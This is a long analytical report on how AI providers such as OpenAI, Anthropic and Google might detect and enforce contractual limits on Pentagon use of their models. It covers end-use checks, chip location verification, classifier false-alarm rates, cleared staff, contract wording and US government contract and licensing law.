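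Self-reporting was probably the only practical way to count missiles near the front, and nothing suggests that Ukraine abused it. The Special Inspector General for Operation Atlantic Resolve's *Operation Atlantic Resolve Including U.S. Government Activities Related to Ukraine* (2026) relays a statement from the US command in Europe that the Pentagon has found no credible evidence of illicit diversion or misuse. The claim about diversion rests on a good deal of counting, but the claim about misuse is weaker, given what GAO found about the programme's design. The improvement also depended on the customer wanting the supplier to know. An AI provider that relied on a ministry to review its own logs would depend on the same goodwill, with little reason to expect it.

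*Over $13 billion in US military aid to Israel improperly tracked* (Noury, 2025) reports that in Israel, by contrast, the share of closely monitored items for which the Pentagon had records fell from 69% before the Gaza war to 44% in November 2024. Officials also could not track 42 deliveries of more than four million munitions, because Israel had already sent much of the equipment into action. Investigators blamed staffing shortages and the conditions of the war. Israel is one of the closest American partners, so access can be this limited even when the buyer is friendly.

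End-use checks can stall when the host government is unwilling to cooperate. Former US officials say that China's commerce ministry long obstructed American checks, according to Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Seeing 'Better' End-Use Checks in China* (2022). Under a US Commerce Department policy introduced in October 2022, a company would go on the Unverified List, which brings extra scrutiny, if its host government's inaction blocked a check for 60 days. After a further 60-day process it could go on the Entity List, under which suppliers need a licence to sell to it. The following month Che, a reporter in Beijing for the *South China Morning Post*, wrote that Chinese companies were contacting US officials to ask for checks.

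The numbers fit this account. Commerce selected 62 exports to China and Hong Kong for post-shipment checks in fiscal 2022 and 238 in fiscal 2023, which began a week before the new policy. The policy may not explain the whole increase, because China also lifted its pandemic travel restrictions that winter. Still, the threat seems to have secured access that requests had not. It worked because the companies wanted American goods, so in this case the supplier's ability to see how its goods were used depended on the customer's need for them.

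Even after the increase, Commerce checked very few exports. The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security's Enforcement Efforts* (2026) counted 642 checks for 9.35 million exports to China and Hong Kong over five years, or about one in 14,600. Of those checks, 99 were still open in the bureau's computer system, and in 23 of them no officer had made the visit. Managers learned of this from the auditors. The system could not send reminders, so supervisors had to look through the cases one at a time. In 13 other cases, the check had a bad result, but nobody had put the Chinese parties on the internal watch list that triggers closer screening.

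### Verifying where AI chips are

AI chips are valuable and easy to resell, so occasional visits are a poor way to keep track of them. In May 2025 US senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act, which would require exported high-end AI chips to have a way to verify their location. It would also require exporters to tell the Commerce Department if they learned that a chip had been diverted. In July 2025 the White House's AI Action Plan recommended exploring location verification. Supporters of the idea gained a large example in March 2026, when prosecutors accused three people, including a co-founder of Super Micro, of conspiring to send $2.5 billion worth of the company's servers to China through companies in Southeast Asia.

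The usual proposal for checking a chip's location relies on the speed of light. A trusted server at a known place sends the chip a random number, the chip signs it with a secret key and returns it, and the server measures the delay. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so each millisecond of the round trip allows at most 100 kilometres of distance. If a chip answers a server in Singapore within 5 milliseconds, it is within 500 kilometres. An answer from Shenzhen, roughly 2,600 kilometres away, would take at least 26 milliseconds. The method can only set a maximum distance, because a slow network makes a nearby chip look far away. A chip that never goes online can't answer, and somebody who extracted its key could answer from another machine.

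Reuters reported in December 2025 that Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, had built location software that customers could choose to install. The company has had to be careful about this because Chinese regulators summoned it in July 2025 over alleged tracking and remote shutdown features in one of its chips. Nvidia denied that the chip had such features.

Location verification could check every connected chip daily, which would be a real improvement on sending an officer to one shipment in 14,600, but it adds almost nothing to the enforcement of use restrictions. A chip can sit in a Malaysian data centre, as promised, while a Chinese company rents it over the internet to train a military model. When an AI provider's model runs in a data centre, somebody already knows where it is but may not know what the customer is doing with it.

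### What the text of a request leaves out

A hosted model offers far more information than inspections do. Software can record and score every request without a site visit, a visa or a host ministry's permission. Investigators can search saved records months later for patterns that nobody was looking for at the time. Most importantly, a reviewer with the logs can see how the model was used by reading what the analyst asked and what the model answered, whereas an inspector in a missile store sees only missiles in storage.

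A request shows the provider only part of the work. An analyst who uploads 3,000 social media posts and asks the model to list the accounts that mention a march on Saturday may be working for a base commander overseas who wants to keep soldiers away from a crowd, or for an office that keeps files on protesters in Chicago. Place names in the posts would sometimes show which, but an office that knew about the monitoring could remove them before uploading the posts.

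The source of the data also matters, at least under OpenAI's contract. In wording added on 2 March 2026, the Pentagon agreed that OpenAI's system "shall not be intentionally used" for domestic surveillance of Americans, including through personal data bought from commercial sellers. To detect a breach, a reviewer would therefore have to know what the analyst intended and how the Pentagon obtained the data, and a spreadsheet of coordinates shows neither. Laperruque (2026), in *Five Unresolved Issues in OpenAI's Deal With the Department of Defense*, gives the example of US Special Operations Command, which bought bulk location data from a Muslim prayer app with 98 million users. If only 1% of them were American, the military would have had location records on nearly a million Americans, and it could have said it was not deliberately tracking any of them.

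Laperruque also asks what would stop the intelligence agencies that OpenAI's contract excludes from having another part of the Pentagon run a task for them. A log would show which account made the request, but not whether an excluded agency had asked for it.

The provider also cannot see what happens to the answer once the analyst copies it out of the application. A list of accounts might go into a report that nobody reads or to a police force. The provider has the same problem with the limit on autonomous weapons. Even if the software recorded an officer's approval of each target, the record might not show whether the officer had considered the target carefully. Laperruque cites Israel's "Lavender" system, whose operators spent less than a minute on each target it generated and described themselves as a rubber stamp.

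A serious counterargument is that models now do much longer pieces of work, which makes the purpose easier to infer. A chatbot in 2023 typically received a paragraph and returned one, whereas an agent that spends a day building a database of protesters needs instructions, files and access to other systems, and its record may run to hundreds of steps. Software developers also give a model standing instructions that describe the job. A provider that can read whole sessions should therefore recognise many breaches that no single request would reveal, although a customer can make this harder by dividing the work among sessions or describing it falsely.

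All of this works only if the provider can read the records. Anthropic could not read even the risk scores that Claude Gov's monitor produced. On a classified network, the requests are often secret, so the provider's ordinary safety team can't read them.

### A million requests a day

Another problem is that breaches are rare, so most of the requests a classifier flags may be innocent. Suppose a department sends a model 1,000,000 requests a day, 20 of which break the rules, and a classifier catches 95% of forbidden requests and wrongly flags 0.1% of innocent ones. These numbers are invented, but not unreasonable. Each day, the classifier would flag about 19 forbidden requests and about 1,000 innocent ones.

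The classifier flags 19 of the 20 forbidden requests. It also flags 0.1% of the other 999,980, or about 1,000. A reviewer who opens the day's queue therefore finds 1,019 requests, of which fewer than 2% are real breaches. In general, if *b* is the share of requests that break the rules, *s* the share of those that the classifier catches, and *f* the share of innocent requests that it flags by mistake, then

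share of alarms that are real = *sb* / (*sb* + *f*(1 − *b*))

When *b* is 0.00002, the result depends mostly on *f*. A perfect catch rate would add one true alarm a day and would still leave 1,000 false ones.

At five minutes per alarm, each day's queue takes about 85 hours to read. That requires 11 people on eight-hour shifts, or about 15 working five-day weeks if the department uses the model every day, and all of them need a clearance. Blocking flagged requests automatically would avoid this work but would also stop 1,000 legitimate military requests a day, and complaints would soon reach the people who negotiate the contract.

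The example is not pessimistic compared with published error rates. Anthropic reported in early 2025 that its classifiers had stopped over 95% of a large batch of attempts to extract dangerous information, mostly about chemical weapons, while raising refusals of ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points. At that false-alarm rate, the queue would be nearly four times as long and need about 40 reviewers. Domestic surveillance is also much harder to recognise from text than instructions for making a nerve agent. No developer has published comparable figures for surveillance requests on a classified network, where the catch rate may be far below 95%.

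A provider can reduce this problem by counting alarms for each user instead of treating each request separately. Suppose the million daily requests come from 10,000 people who send 100 each. An average innocent user sets off a false alarm once every ten days. If all 20 forbidden requests come from one person, that person sets off 19 alarms in a day and goes to the top of a list ranked by alarms. This works only if the provider can tell users apart, which it can't do if a contractor's application sends everything through a single account. It also assumes that false alarms are spread evenly across users, but an analyst whose lawful job is tracking foreign agents would probably set them off all day.

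A second, slower model could also reread the queue before a person does. If it dismissed 95% of the false alarms and kept 95% of the real ones, about 50 false and 18 real would be left, and one reviewer could finish them within the day. This estimate is optimistic, because the second model might well repeat the first one's mistakes. Even so, a company with good models could probably solve the labour problem. The harder problem is judging the 68 remaining requests, when one might contain a list of accounts and a question about Saturday but no explanation of why anybody wants to know.

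### Company staff with clearances

OpenAI's answer to this is its cleared engineers and safety researchers, although it did not announce how many there would be or what they could access. They have one important advantage over classifiers. If the missing information is the purpose of the work, people who work with the office are the most likely way to get it, because an engineer who helps build a tool has to learn what it is for and will hear things in meetings that nobody types into a model.

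However, a clearance does not let its holder read everything on the network, because US rules also require a "need to know". This means that the person's work must require the information, and the agency decides whether it does. An engineer who maintains a logistics tool may have no access to the work of a targeting cell in the same building. An office that wanted to hide something from OpenAI could avoid asking the company's engineers for help.

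The case of Mark Klein suggests how much a technician can learn by accident. While working for the telephone company AT&T in San Francisco, he found that equipment was copying internet traffic into a locked room connected with the NSA, and he made documents about it public in 2006. He could tell from the wiring that the traffic was being copied, but not what the agency did with the copies. Because he had no clearance, he was also freer to speak than OpenAI's staff will be.

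A cleared employee who discovers a breach of the use restrictions has few people to tell. The employee can share classified details only with colleagues who have a clearance and a need to know. That may include a few senior managers, since a company with access to secrets must have some cleared executives, but it would usually exclude most of the board and the safety team at headquarters. Telling a newspaper could be a crime. The employee can go to an inspector general or certain committees of Congress, and the law gives contractors' staff some protection for doing so. But those channels exist mainly for reporting illegal conduct, waste and abuse of authority. If the government's lawyers have approved a programme and only OpenAI's red line forbids it, an inspector general might reasonably conclude that there is nothing to investigate.

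As a result, executives who learned of a breach could in principle end the contract, but they could not tell shareholders, staff or a court in open session what had happened. Their silence would weaken any penalty that depends on publicity, because outsiders would have only the government's account of the dispute.

The government customer also chooses which of the provider's employees can monitor its use of the model. A Pentagon agency, the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency, vets most contractors' staff for clearances. In *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988), the US Supreme Court held that nobody has a right to a clearance and that an employment appeals board could not review the merits of a decision to refuse one. An employee who lost access after raising awkward questions would struggle to prove that the questions were the reason. The Pentagon could also leave the clearance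 in place and ask the provider for a different engineer.

A defence official told GAO that embassy staff who inspect arms might not report badly stored night-vision devices, because they worried about disrupting relations with the host country. Their main job is to make the arms relationship work, and they do the monitoring alongside it. OpenAI's engineers are in much the same position, since they are there to help the military use the product. The safety researchers have less of a conflict, so OpenAI should want them, rather than the engineers, to review flagged requests and report to managers outside the sales side of the business.

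Even then, OpenAI's researchers would have access only as long as the Pentagon allowed it. When China's commerce ministry kept American officers out, the US Commerce Department could threaten to put the companies concerned on a trade blacklist. OpenAI's nearest equivalent, if the Pentagon kept its researchers out, would be to threaten to withdraw the model.

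## Who decides that a restriction was broken, and what the provider may do

Suppose OpenAI's researchers find a use of the model that looks forbidden, and the Pentagon replies that it is lawful. Somebody has to decide who is right, and if OpenAI is, it still needs a lawful way to act. The entitlement premise covers both steps. Hosting the model may help a good deal with enforcing a clause once its meaning is settled, but it doesn't help decide what the clause means.

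### A plain ban or a reference to the law

Anthropic asked for a contract that forbade mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons outright, with the company keeping the power to enforce both limits. OpenAI's published contract lets the Pentagon use the system for "all lawful purposes" and defines most of the exceptions by reference to existing laws and policies, which the Pentagon, unlike a supplier, applies every day. Tillipman sees this as the key difference between the two approaches because it determines who interprets the limits.

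When the customer is the government that makes the law, a provider should prefer a contract that names the forbidden uses over one that forbids whatever the law forbids. The two contracts may rule out the same uses when they are signed, but the government can change what the second one forbids by changing the law.

Under OpenAI's wording, the company often has to argue that the government has misread its own law, sometimes without knowing how the government reads it. A plain ban would also have left disputes, such as how many people the military must watch before surveillance is "mass", but they would have been about facts and ordinary words, which a company may be able to judge as well as the military can.

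The effect of the contract's weapons clause depends on the laws and policies it refers to. OpenAI's announced red line rules out using its technology to direct autonomous weapons, but the contract rules out only "independently" directing them, and only where law, regulation or Pentagon policy "requires human control". The main policy, Pentagon Directive 3000.09, instead calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" and lets senior officials approve autonomous weapons after a review. A Pentagon lawyer could therefore argue that the clause forbids very little.

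The original surveillance clause has a similar gap. It bars "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information, but nearly every surveillance programme has some constraint. Even the NSA's bulk collection of phone records was arguably constrained, because a secret court limited the searches analysts could run. Laperruque adds that the legal authorities named in the contract have seldom stopped large programmes. Executive Order 12333, one of the rules the Pentagon promises to follow, was the basis for several programmes that collected data on millions of people.

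In March, after a public backlash, OpenAI added a ban on intentional domestic surveillance to the agreement. This improved the wording, but the ban begins with "Consistent with applicable laws". That phrase could reinforce the ban by noting that the law also forbids such surveillance, or it could limit the ban to what the law already forbids, in which case the ban adds nothing. Tillipman thinks the structure of the rest of the agreement favours the limiting reading.

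The word "intentionally" causes more trouble in practice. Tillipman points out that, without a definition of domestic surveillance, compliance may depend on how officials describe a task and hardly at all on its effect. If they describe it as a search for foreigners, surveillance of the Americans whose records the model also reads may count as unintentional.

In the next sentence, the one most favorable to OpenAI, the Pentagon states that it "understands" the limit to prohibit deliberate tracking, surveillance or monitoring of Americans, including through the "use" of personal data bought from commercial sellers. This interpretation is the customer's own and doesn't depend on a statute. A government lawyer who later claimed that bought data fell outside the limit would have to argue against wording the Pentagon had agreed to.

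### Freezing the law at signing

OpenAI maintains that its contract fixes the surveillance and weapons laws "as they exist today", even if Congress or the Pentagon later loosens them.

The freeze is hard to find in the clauses that OpenAI published. Of the rules they cite, only the weapons directive has a date that would fix a version, 25 January 2023, and that date appears in a sentence about testing. The surveillance laws carry the years in which Congress first passed them, 1947 and 1978. Congress has amended both many times since, and nobody thinks the contract applies the 1978 text. Lawyers normally take such a reference to mean the law as amended, which leaves open whether amendments passed after the contract was signed count. The unpublished parts of the agreement may settle this, but as Tillipman notes, the public can't tell how the freeze works without the full text.

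Even a well-drafted freeze would protect OpenAI only against new statutes and policies. It wouldn't stop the government from reading an old statute in a new way, as it did to collect the phone records. A freeze could also work against the company. Laperruque recalls the Justice Department memos of 2001 that secretly approved dragnet surveillance and torture. Officials treated those memos as law for several years, though the government later disowned their legal reasoning. If a similar memo was in force when OpenAI signed, the Pentagon could argue that the contract had frozen that memo's reading of the law too, and OpenAI might never have seen it.

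### A search through bought location data

Here is an example of where the wording matters. Laperruque suggests that the military might want to sort purchased data to track movements across the parts of the border that the government has designated "National Defense Areas". Suppose a command there buys location records for 6 million phones on both sides of the Mexican border, about 2 million of which belong to US residents. An analyst tells an agent built on OpenAI's model to find every phone that crossed at night, away from an official crossing, and to work out where its owner sleeps. The agent returns 4,000 phones, 900 of which are at American addresses overnight. The analyst picks one in Tucson and asks where it has been for the past six months.

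This example uses invented numbers, but the legal dispute is real. In 2018, in *Carpenter v. United States*, the Supreme Court held that the police generally need a warrant to get a week or more of a person's location records from a phone company. The government maintains that it can buy similar records from a broker without one. According to Laperruque, it has never published its reasoning, despite years of questions from Congress, and no independent court has ruled on the practice. So the command's lawyers will approve the purchase as lawful, and OpenAI cannot cite a court ruling against it.

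Anthropic would have had a strong case against the first search under its proposed ban. The agent went through the movements of 2 million people living in the United States, and it would be odd not to call that mass domestic surveillance.

OpenAI's contract probably permits the same search. Some internal rule will have constrained the monitoring. The command was looking for smugglers, so it can call the surveillance of Americans incidental. It can also use an older argument, which Laperruque describes, that "surveillance" means only collecting data, not searching data the government already holds. The Pentagon's statement about the "use" of bought data weakens that argument considerably. But the statement covers only "deliberate" tracking of Americans, and the command would deny that it was tracking any particular American.

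The question about the Tucson phone is different because the analyst has singled out one person and asked for six months of movements. If the owner is American, this looks like the deliberate tracking through bought data that the added wording prohibits. The command's remaining defence would be that nobody knew the owner's nationality. Intelligence agencies generally must presume that a person in the United States is American unless they have evidence otherwise, but the clauses OpenAI published contain no such presumption.

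The amended contract probably covers the follow-up question but not the bulk search, so it gives substantial protection to the person in Tucson but much less to the other 2 million.

### The "any lawful use" order

The pressure for this kind of wording came from an AI strategy memorandum that the Department of War (2026) issued on 9 January 2026 under the name of its secretary, Pete Hegseth. The memo orders the under secretary for acquisition to put standard "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services within 180 days, by 8 July. It also calls for models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications".

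Other parts of the memo help explain why. Hegseth wanted the military to have the newest models within 30 days of public release, and made this a primary criterion for choosing suppliers. A new board could waive any requirement that wasn't in a statute. Given these priorities, a usage policy written by the supplier rather than the Pentagon was one more delay.

It is not clear whether the department ever produced the standard clause. *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* (Harper, 2026) reports that the department published contract templates for a related order in October, but these implement President Trump's rules on "truth-seeking" and "ideological neutrality", and the article does not mention "any lawful use". The department may have lost interest in a template because the eight companies in Senator Warren's letter had all agreed to "lawful operational use" without one.

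The General Services Administration (GSA), which arranges purchasing for much of the civilian government, tried something similar and then retreated. Agencies that buy commercial products through GSA typically get only the rights in the vendor's standard commercial licence, as far as federal law allows, according to the law firm Wiley's *GSA Delays Rollout of AI Procurement Terms and Conditions*. A usage policy written into that licence would ordinarily apply to the agency too.

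In March 2026, GSA circulated a draft clause, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), that would have reversed this. It would have given the government an irrevocable licence, for the length of the contract, to use an AI system for any lawful government purpose. The system "must not refuse" to produce outputs or analyses because of the vendor's discretionary policies. The clause would have overridden any conflicting vendor terms.

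Under the draft, the ban on refusals does not require a vendor to retrain the model or alter its weights. A vendor could therefore apparently keep a refusal trained into the model but would have to remove a filter that blocked the same request. Gibson Dunn's *GSA AI Procurement Rules Would Introduce New Disclosure and Use Rights Requirements* (2026) likewise interprets the rule as covering filters and other guardrails that operate while the model is running. OpenAI relies on these kinds of guardrails to enforce its limits on the Pentagon's use of its models, although the GSA clause would not have governed that deal.

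The March draft would also have allowed a vendor's staff to review government data only where strictly necessary to provide the service or respond to an incident, and would have let the government see a log of every access. Reviewing data for breaches of the vendor's own policy would have been hard to justify on either ground.

After industry objected, GSA published a much softer version in June. The new licence covered only the purposes and scope of work defined in each contract (Crowell & Moring, *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback*, 2026). GSA also dropped the ban on refusals (Wiley, *GSA Seeks Comment on Updated AI Contract Clause*).

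The final clause took effect on 19 October 2026 as a "class deviation", a change that an agency can use at once while it prepares a formal rule. Some of its terms still favour the government. *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, also by Wiley, notes that it overrides any conflicting vendor policy or terms of service. A provider that wants a use restriction to survive should therefore negotiate it into the contract rather than rely on a policy on its website. Will (2026), in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*, adds that the government may suspend its use of a model at any time, whereas the June draft had allowed this only until the vendor fixed a performance problem.

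### What Google and xAI accepted

Google reached its own agreement for classified work in April 2026. Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026) confirmed through a source that the agreement allows "all lawful use". More detailed terms come from a report in The Information that Reuters could not verify, according to The Jerusalem Post. A spokesperson for Google's government business told The Information that the agreement amended an existing contract.

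By that account, the agreement gives Google no right to "control or veto" the government's lawful operational decisions. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Google Joins OpenAI, xAI for a Classified AI Deal with Pentagon* reports that, under the agreement, the system is not meant for domestic mass surveillance or autonomous weapons, and "should not be used" for either "without appropriate human oversight and control".

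This clause covers more than OpenAI's in one respect: it expressly includes target selection in autonomous weapons, so it would apply to a model in a data centre that picks targets for drones. But "should not" is weaker than "shall not", and the words about human oversight may qualify the restriction on mass surveillance as well as the one on autonomous weapons. If so, the Pentagon could carry out mass surveillance of Americans with appropriate human oversight. Alex Turner, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, publicly criticised the wording as "aspirational language with no legal restrictions".

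Google did not address the veto in its reply, which appears in the Washington Examiner's *Google agrees to deal with Pentagon for AI usage in classified projects*. It said it is proud to support national security as part of a group of AI and cloud companies, in areas such as logistics, cybersecurity and the defence of critical infrastructure.

Much less is public about xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. It had a classified agreement before Google did and reportedly accepted the "all lawful use" standard in February 2026.

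| Company | Uses allowed | Domestic surveillance | Autonomous weapons | Control of the filters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (terms it sought) | Everything outside its two bans | No mass surveillance | No fully autonomous weapons | The company would enforce its own limits |
| OpenAI | All lawful purposes | No intentional surveillance, "consistent with applicable laws" | No independent direction where rules require human control | OpenAI, by its own account |
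| Google (as reported) | Any lawful government purpose | Should not happen "without appropriate human oversight and control" | Same wording, including target selection | Google, which must adjust them when the government asks |
| xAI (as reported) | All lawful use | No published limit | No published limit | Not public |

OpenAI got stricter terms than its competitors, at least in writing. It asked the Pentagon to offer the same terms to every AI company, but Google's terms are reportedly looser, so either the Pentagon did not offer Google those terms or Google did not insist on them.

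### When a filter blocks a lawful request

If OpenAI's classifier blocks a lawful request, the company's "full discretion" over its safety stack conflicts with the Pentagon's right to use the system for all lawful purposes. Tillipman raised this problem in March and called it unresolved.

On the wording alone, OpenAI has a decent argument. Under the contract, the Pentagon "may use" the system for all lawful purposes. That is a permission, and it isn't obviously a promise that the system will carry out every lawful request, just as permission to drive a hired car on any public road isn't a promise that the car can handle every road. The same sentence subjects use to "well-established safety and oversight protocols", which might include OpenAI's filters. Courts also tend to prefer a specific term to a general one, and a clause giving OpenAI discretion over its safety stack would be specific.

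But OpenAI did not publish such a clause. The words "full discretion" appear in its description of the deal but not in the contract language it quoted. They may be in the redacted section on oversight. If they are not, the Pentagon could reply that it paid for a system it may use for all lawful purposes, and that a supplier who blocks a whole category of those purposes isn't delivering it.

Other drafters dealt with the problem directly. Google reportedly agreed to change its filters at the government's request, so the government's view prevails. GSA's March draft reached the same result by banning the refusals, but GSA later dropped the ban. Tillipman reads Hegseth's memo as broad enough to cover filters as well as contract terms, and infers that the department doesn't want to rely on a model that refuses lawful requests. Altman seems to have accepted part of this when he told staff, "You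 do not get to make operational decisions."

If a filter blocked a few requests a month, OpenAI could probably defend it as a general safety measure. A filter that stopped the border command's whole search would be harder to defend, because the Pentagon would see it as a company overruling the Pentagon's own lawyers.

### Keep working and complain later

Even if the Pentagon had clearly broken its contract with OpenAI, OpenAI might not be able to terminate it, because US government contracts differ from ordinary contracts. OpenAI has said publicly that it could terminate, "as with any contract".

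Most of them follow a rulebook called the Federal Acquisition Regulation. Its standard clauses let the government end a contract for its own convenience or because the supplier failed to perform, and give the supplier no matching right. They also require the supplier to "proceed diligently" with the work while a dispute is pending. A supplier who thinks the government is in the wrong must normally use the process in the Contract Disputes Act of 1978:

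1. The supplier sends a written claim to the contracting officer, the official who manages the contract for the agency.
2. The officer decides the claim. For larger claims the officer has 60 days either to decide or to name a date for deciding.
3. A supplier who loses has 90 days to appeal to a board of contract appeals, or a year to sue in the US Court of Federal Claims.
4. The board or court hears the case afresh, which often takes years, and usually awards money if the supplier wins.

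A government employee therefore makes the first decision, and the supplier keeps working throughout the dispute. GSA's standard terms for commercial software have been more explicit since 2018. They bar a vendor from suspending or revoking the government's rights on its own initiative, and require a vendor that believes an agency is in breach to bring a claim while it continues to perform.

Two rules favour the provider. First, it can file a claim that asks only for an interpretation of the contract, so OpenAI could in principle seek a ruling on what "intentionally" means without asking for money or cutting anybody off. Second, a serious enough breach by the government releases the supplier from its duty to carry on. In *Malone v. United States* (1988), a federal appeals court excused a painting contractor from finishing a job on military housing because the government had materially breached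 the contract.

Malone's dispute was about the quality of paintwork, which a judge can inspect. A dispute about surveillance or targeting would involve secrets, and a court may refuse to decide it if the evidence would expose them. In 1988 the Navy hired General Dynamics and McDonnell Douglas to develop a stealth aircraft, the A-12. It cancelled the contract in 1991, blaming the companies for delays, and demanded back $1.35 billion it had paid them. The companies answered that the government had withheld stealth knowledge it had gained in earlier secret programmes. Proving this would have exposed military secrets, so in *General Dynamics v. United States* (2011) the Supreme Court refused to decide who was at fault and left both sides where they stood when they went to court. The companies kept the $1.35 billion but did not get the further $1.2 billion they claimed. The dispute was settled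 in 2014.

If the Pentagon claimed secrecy in a case about OpenAI's models, the company might never get a ruling on whether the Pentagon had broken its restriction. But the A-12 rule could also help a provider that had already stopped the service, because the court would leave the parties where it found them and not order the provider to start again. The rule has not been tested in a dispute over an AI model.

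### Agreements outside the rulebook

All of this changes if the deal is an "other transaction" agreement. Congress created this type of contract so that agencies could work with companies that would not accept the usual procurement rules, and the Pentagon often uses it for prototypes. Tillipman reports that Anthropic's July 2025 agreement, worth up to $200 million, was an other transaction. The $200 million award that the Pentagon announced for OpenAI in June 2025 was one too. OpenAI has not named the type of contract behind its classified deal, but the released documents describe an amendment signed on 27 February 2026. If that amendment was to the 2025 award, the classified deal is probably also an other transaction.

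The Contract Disputes Act doesn't apply to these agreements. The parties can copy its procedures into the agreement or write their own. According to Tillipman, termination rights and remedies exist only if the parties negotiated them.

The provider has no standard process for resolving a dispute, but it also has no automatic duty to keep working during one. With enough bargaining power, it could negotiate a right to suspend the service and the appointment of a neutral person with a security clearance to decide quickly whether a restriction was broken. OpenAI negotiated its deal in a few days, and Altman later admitted it was rushed, which makes it less likely that OpenAI obtained a right to suspend. If it had one, it had good reason to mention it when it was trying to calm the public, but it mentioned only termination.

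Tillipman also objects that, even if OpenAI's right to terminate is indisputable, ending the contract withdraws the whole technology and does nothing about the use that prompted it. Termination is out of proportion to a small breach. A company is unlikely to take a model away from thousands of logistics officers because one analyst looked up a phone in Tucson, and the analyst's superiors would know that.

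Under both kinds of agreement, when a contractor such as Palantir builds the model into its own product, the AI company's rights may depend on its commercial contract with that contractor. If the Pentagon breaks a restriction, the company may be able to complain only to the contractor, which wants to keep the Pentagon as a customer.

### What software owners have won

The government has broken software licences before, and the owners' experience is a fair guide to what suing afterwards can achieve.

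Bitmanagement, a small German company, made a program that displays three-dimensional maps. The US Navy bought licences for a limited number of users and then installed the program on 429,604 computers. The company sued in 2016 for almost $600 million. An appeals court held in 2021 that the Navy had infringed the copyright. It found that Bitmanagement had implicitly allowed the installations, but only on condition that the Navy ran tracking software to limit how many people used the program at once, which the Navy had failed to do. Bitmanagement then asked for $200 a copy, about $86 million. The Court of Federal Claims awarded $154,400, or about 36 cents a copy, based on how many people had actually used the program. The appeals court upheld the award in January 2025.

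Apptricity, a Texas company, did much better, settling with the US government for $50 million in 2013 after claiming $224.5 million. The Army had used its software to track troops and supplies under a licence for five servers and 150 other devices. Apptricity says it learned that the software was on 93 servers and some 9,000 devices only because an Army official mentioned how widely it was used.

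4DD Holdings sold the government software for combining military and veterans' health records, and later sued it over unlicensed copies. 4DD had trouble proving how many copies there were, because officials and a contractor had wiped or discarded computers that held the evidence. In 2019 the judge penalised the government for destroying evidence. 4DD won millions of dollars in damages, long after the copying.

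None of these companies could have asked a court to make the government stop. Section 1498 of Title 28 of the US Code gives a copyright owner one remedy against the federal government, a suit in the Court of Federal Claims for "reasonable and entire compensation". In effect, the government can take a licence without the owner's agreement and dispute the price later. The same limit on remedies protects a contractor that copies the work for the government with the government's consent. Congress first set this limit for patents, partly because suppliers in the First World War feared that injunctions would halt military production, and extended it to copyright in 1960.

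Even a technical lock may not give the owner a better claim. An Air Force sergeant wrote a program for managing personnel data and gave it an expiry date. He refused to hand over the source code, and Blueport, a company that had acquired the program, failed to agree a licence with the Air Force. The Air Force then had a contractor alter the program so that it would keep running past that date. American copyright law forbids breaking such locks, but in *Blueport v. United States* (2008) an appeals court held that this prohibition could not be enforced against the federal government, because Congress had not consented to such suits. A provider that shipped encrypted weights with expiring keys might likewise be unable to sue under that law if the government broke the encryption.

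All of these disputes were about copying. They help a provider whose weights end up on a government machine without permission, but they help much less with enforcing a use restriction on a hosted model. The border command in the earlier example copied nothing and only sent requests to a service it was paying for, so OpenAI could probably sue only for breach of contract.

OpenAI would then have to show a loss, and there may not be one. Suppose the search used $40,000 worth of computing and the Pentagon paid for it. Damages for breach of contract are supposed to put the injured party where it would have been if the other side had kept its promise. If the Pentagon had kept its promise, it would not have run the search, and OpenAI would have earned $40,000 less. By that measure, the breach left the company slightly better off. The breach may have hurt OpenAI's reputation, but judges usually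 consider that kind of loss too speculative to award. The people whose movements the command searched are not parties to the contract and would get nothing.

A contract could set a fixed payment for each breach, though a US agency may be unable to agree to an open-ended payment. OpenAI has not announced any payment for breaches.

### Stopping a hosted model

Bitmanagement had to go to court because the Navy already had the program. A company that runs its own model can block a request or suspend an account without anyone's permission, and the government must then go to court or find another way to get the service back. This is the main legal advantage that hosting gives a provider. A court case would take years, and the model would be off until it ended.

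The government can claim that the provider breached the contract by suspending access. Under an ordinary federal contract, the outcome would depend on whether the government's conduct was serious enough to release the provider from its duty to keep working. If a judge later decided it wasn't, the government could treat the suspension as a failure to perform and charge the provider for the extra cost of a replacement. If $40 million of work remained on the contract and a replacement cost $60 million, the provider would owe $20 million and lose the remaining revenue. The failure would also go on a record that other agencies check before they award contracts.

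The provider has to take this risk without knowing how a judge will read "intentionally", and perhaps without being able to show the judge its evidence. A cautious general counsel will usually advise against it, but will advise differently about blocking a single request, which the company can describe as the normal operation of its safety systems. Nobody has to declare a breach, and the government has to decide whether one refusal is worth disputing. So the provider's legal position is much stronger when it acts early and narrowly than when it cuts off a whole department as punishment.

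This applies only to providers that control the running model. Anthropic did not control Claude Gov, which ran on other companies' machines, so its position was closer to Bitmanagement's. The government also has stronger options than a lawsuit. It has excluded one supplier for refusing the "any lawful use" term, and it might compel another to keep working.

### Contracts that forbid the switch

A customer that foresees being cut off can negotiate a contract that prevents it, as Israel reportedly did in Project Nimbus. Under this contract, signed in 2021 and worth about $1.2 billion, Google and Amazon provide cloud services to the Israeli government, including its military.

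In October 2025 the Guardian, with the Israeli outlets +972 Magazine and Local Call, reported on leaked Israeli finance ministry documents about the country's cloud contract with Google and Amazon. The documents describe terms that bar the companies from suspending or limiting Israel's access, even if Israel breaks their usual terms of service. The terms also let Israel store or create any data it likes in the cloud. If either company cut off the service, it would face financial penalties and legal action for breach of contract. Israeli officials reportedly wanted these terms because they expected employees, shareholders and activists to press the companies to withdraw.

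Google replied that it had always been clear about the contract and "the Terms of Service and Acceptable Use Policy that govern it", and that nothing had changed. The companies were also alleged to have agreed to signal secretly to Israel when foreign courts demanded its data. Amazon responded that it respects its customers' privacy and has no process for evading its legal obligations. Israel's finance ministry said the suggestion that it makes companies break the law was baseless.

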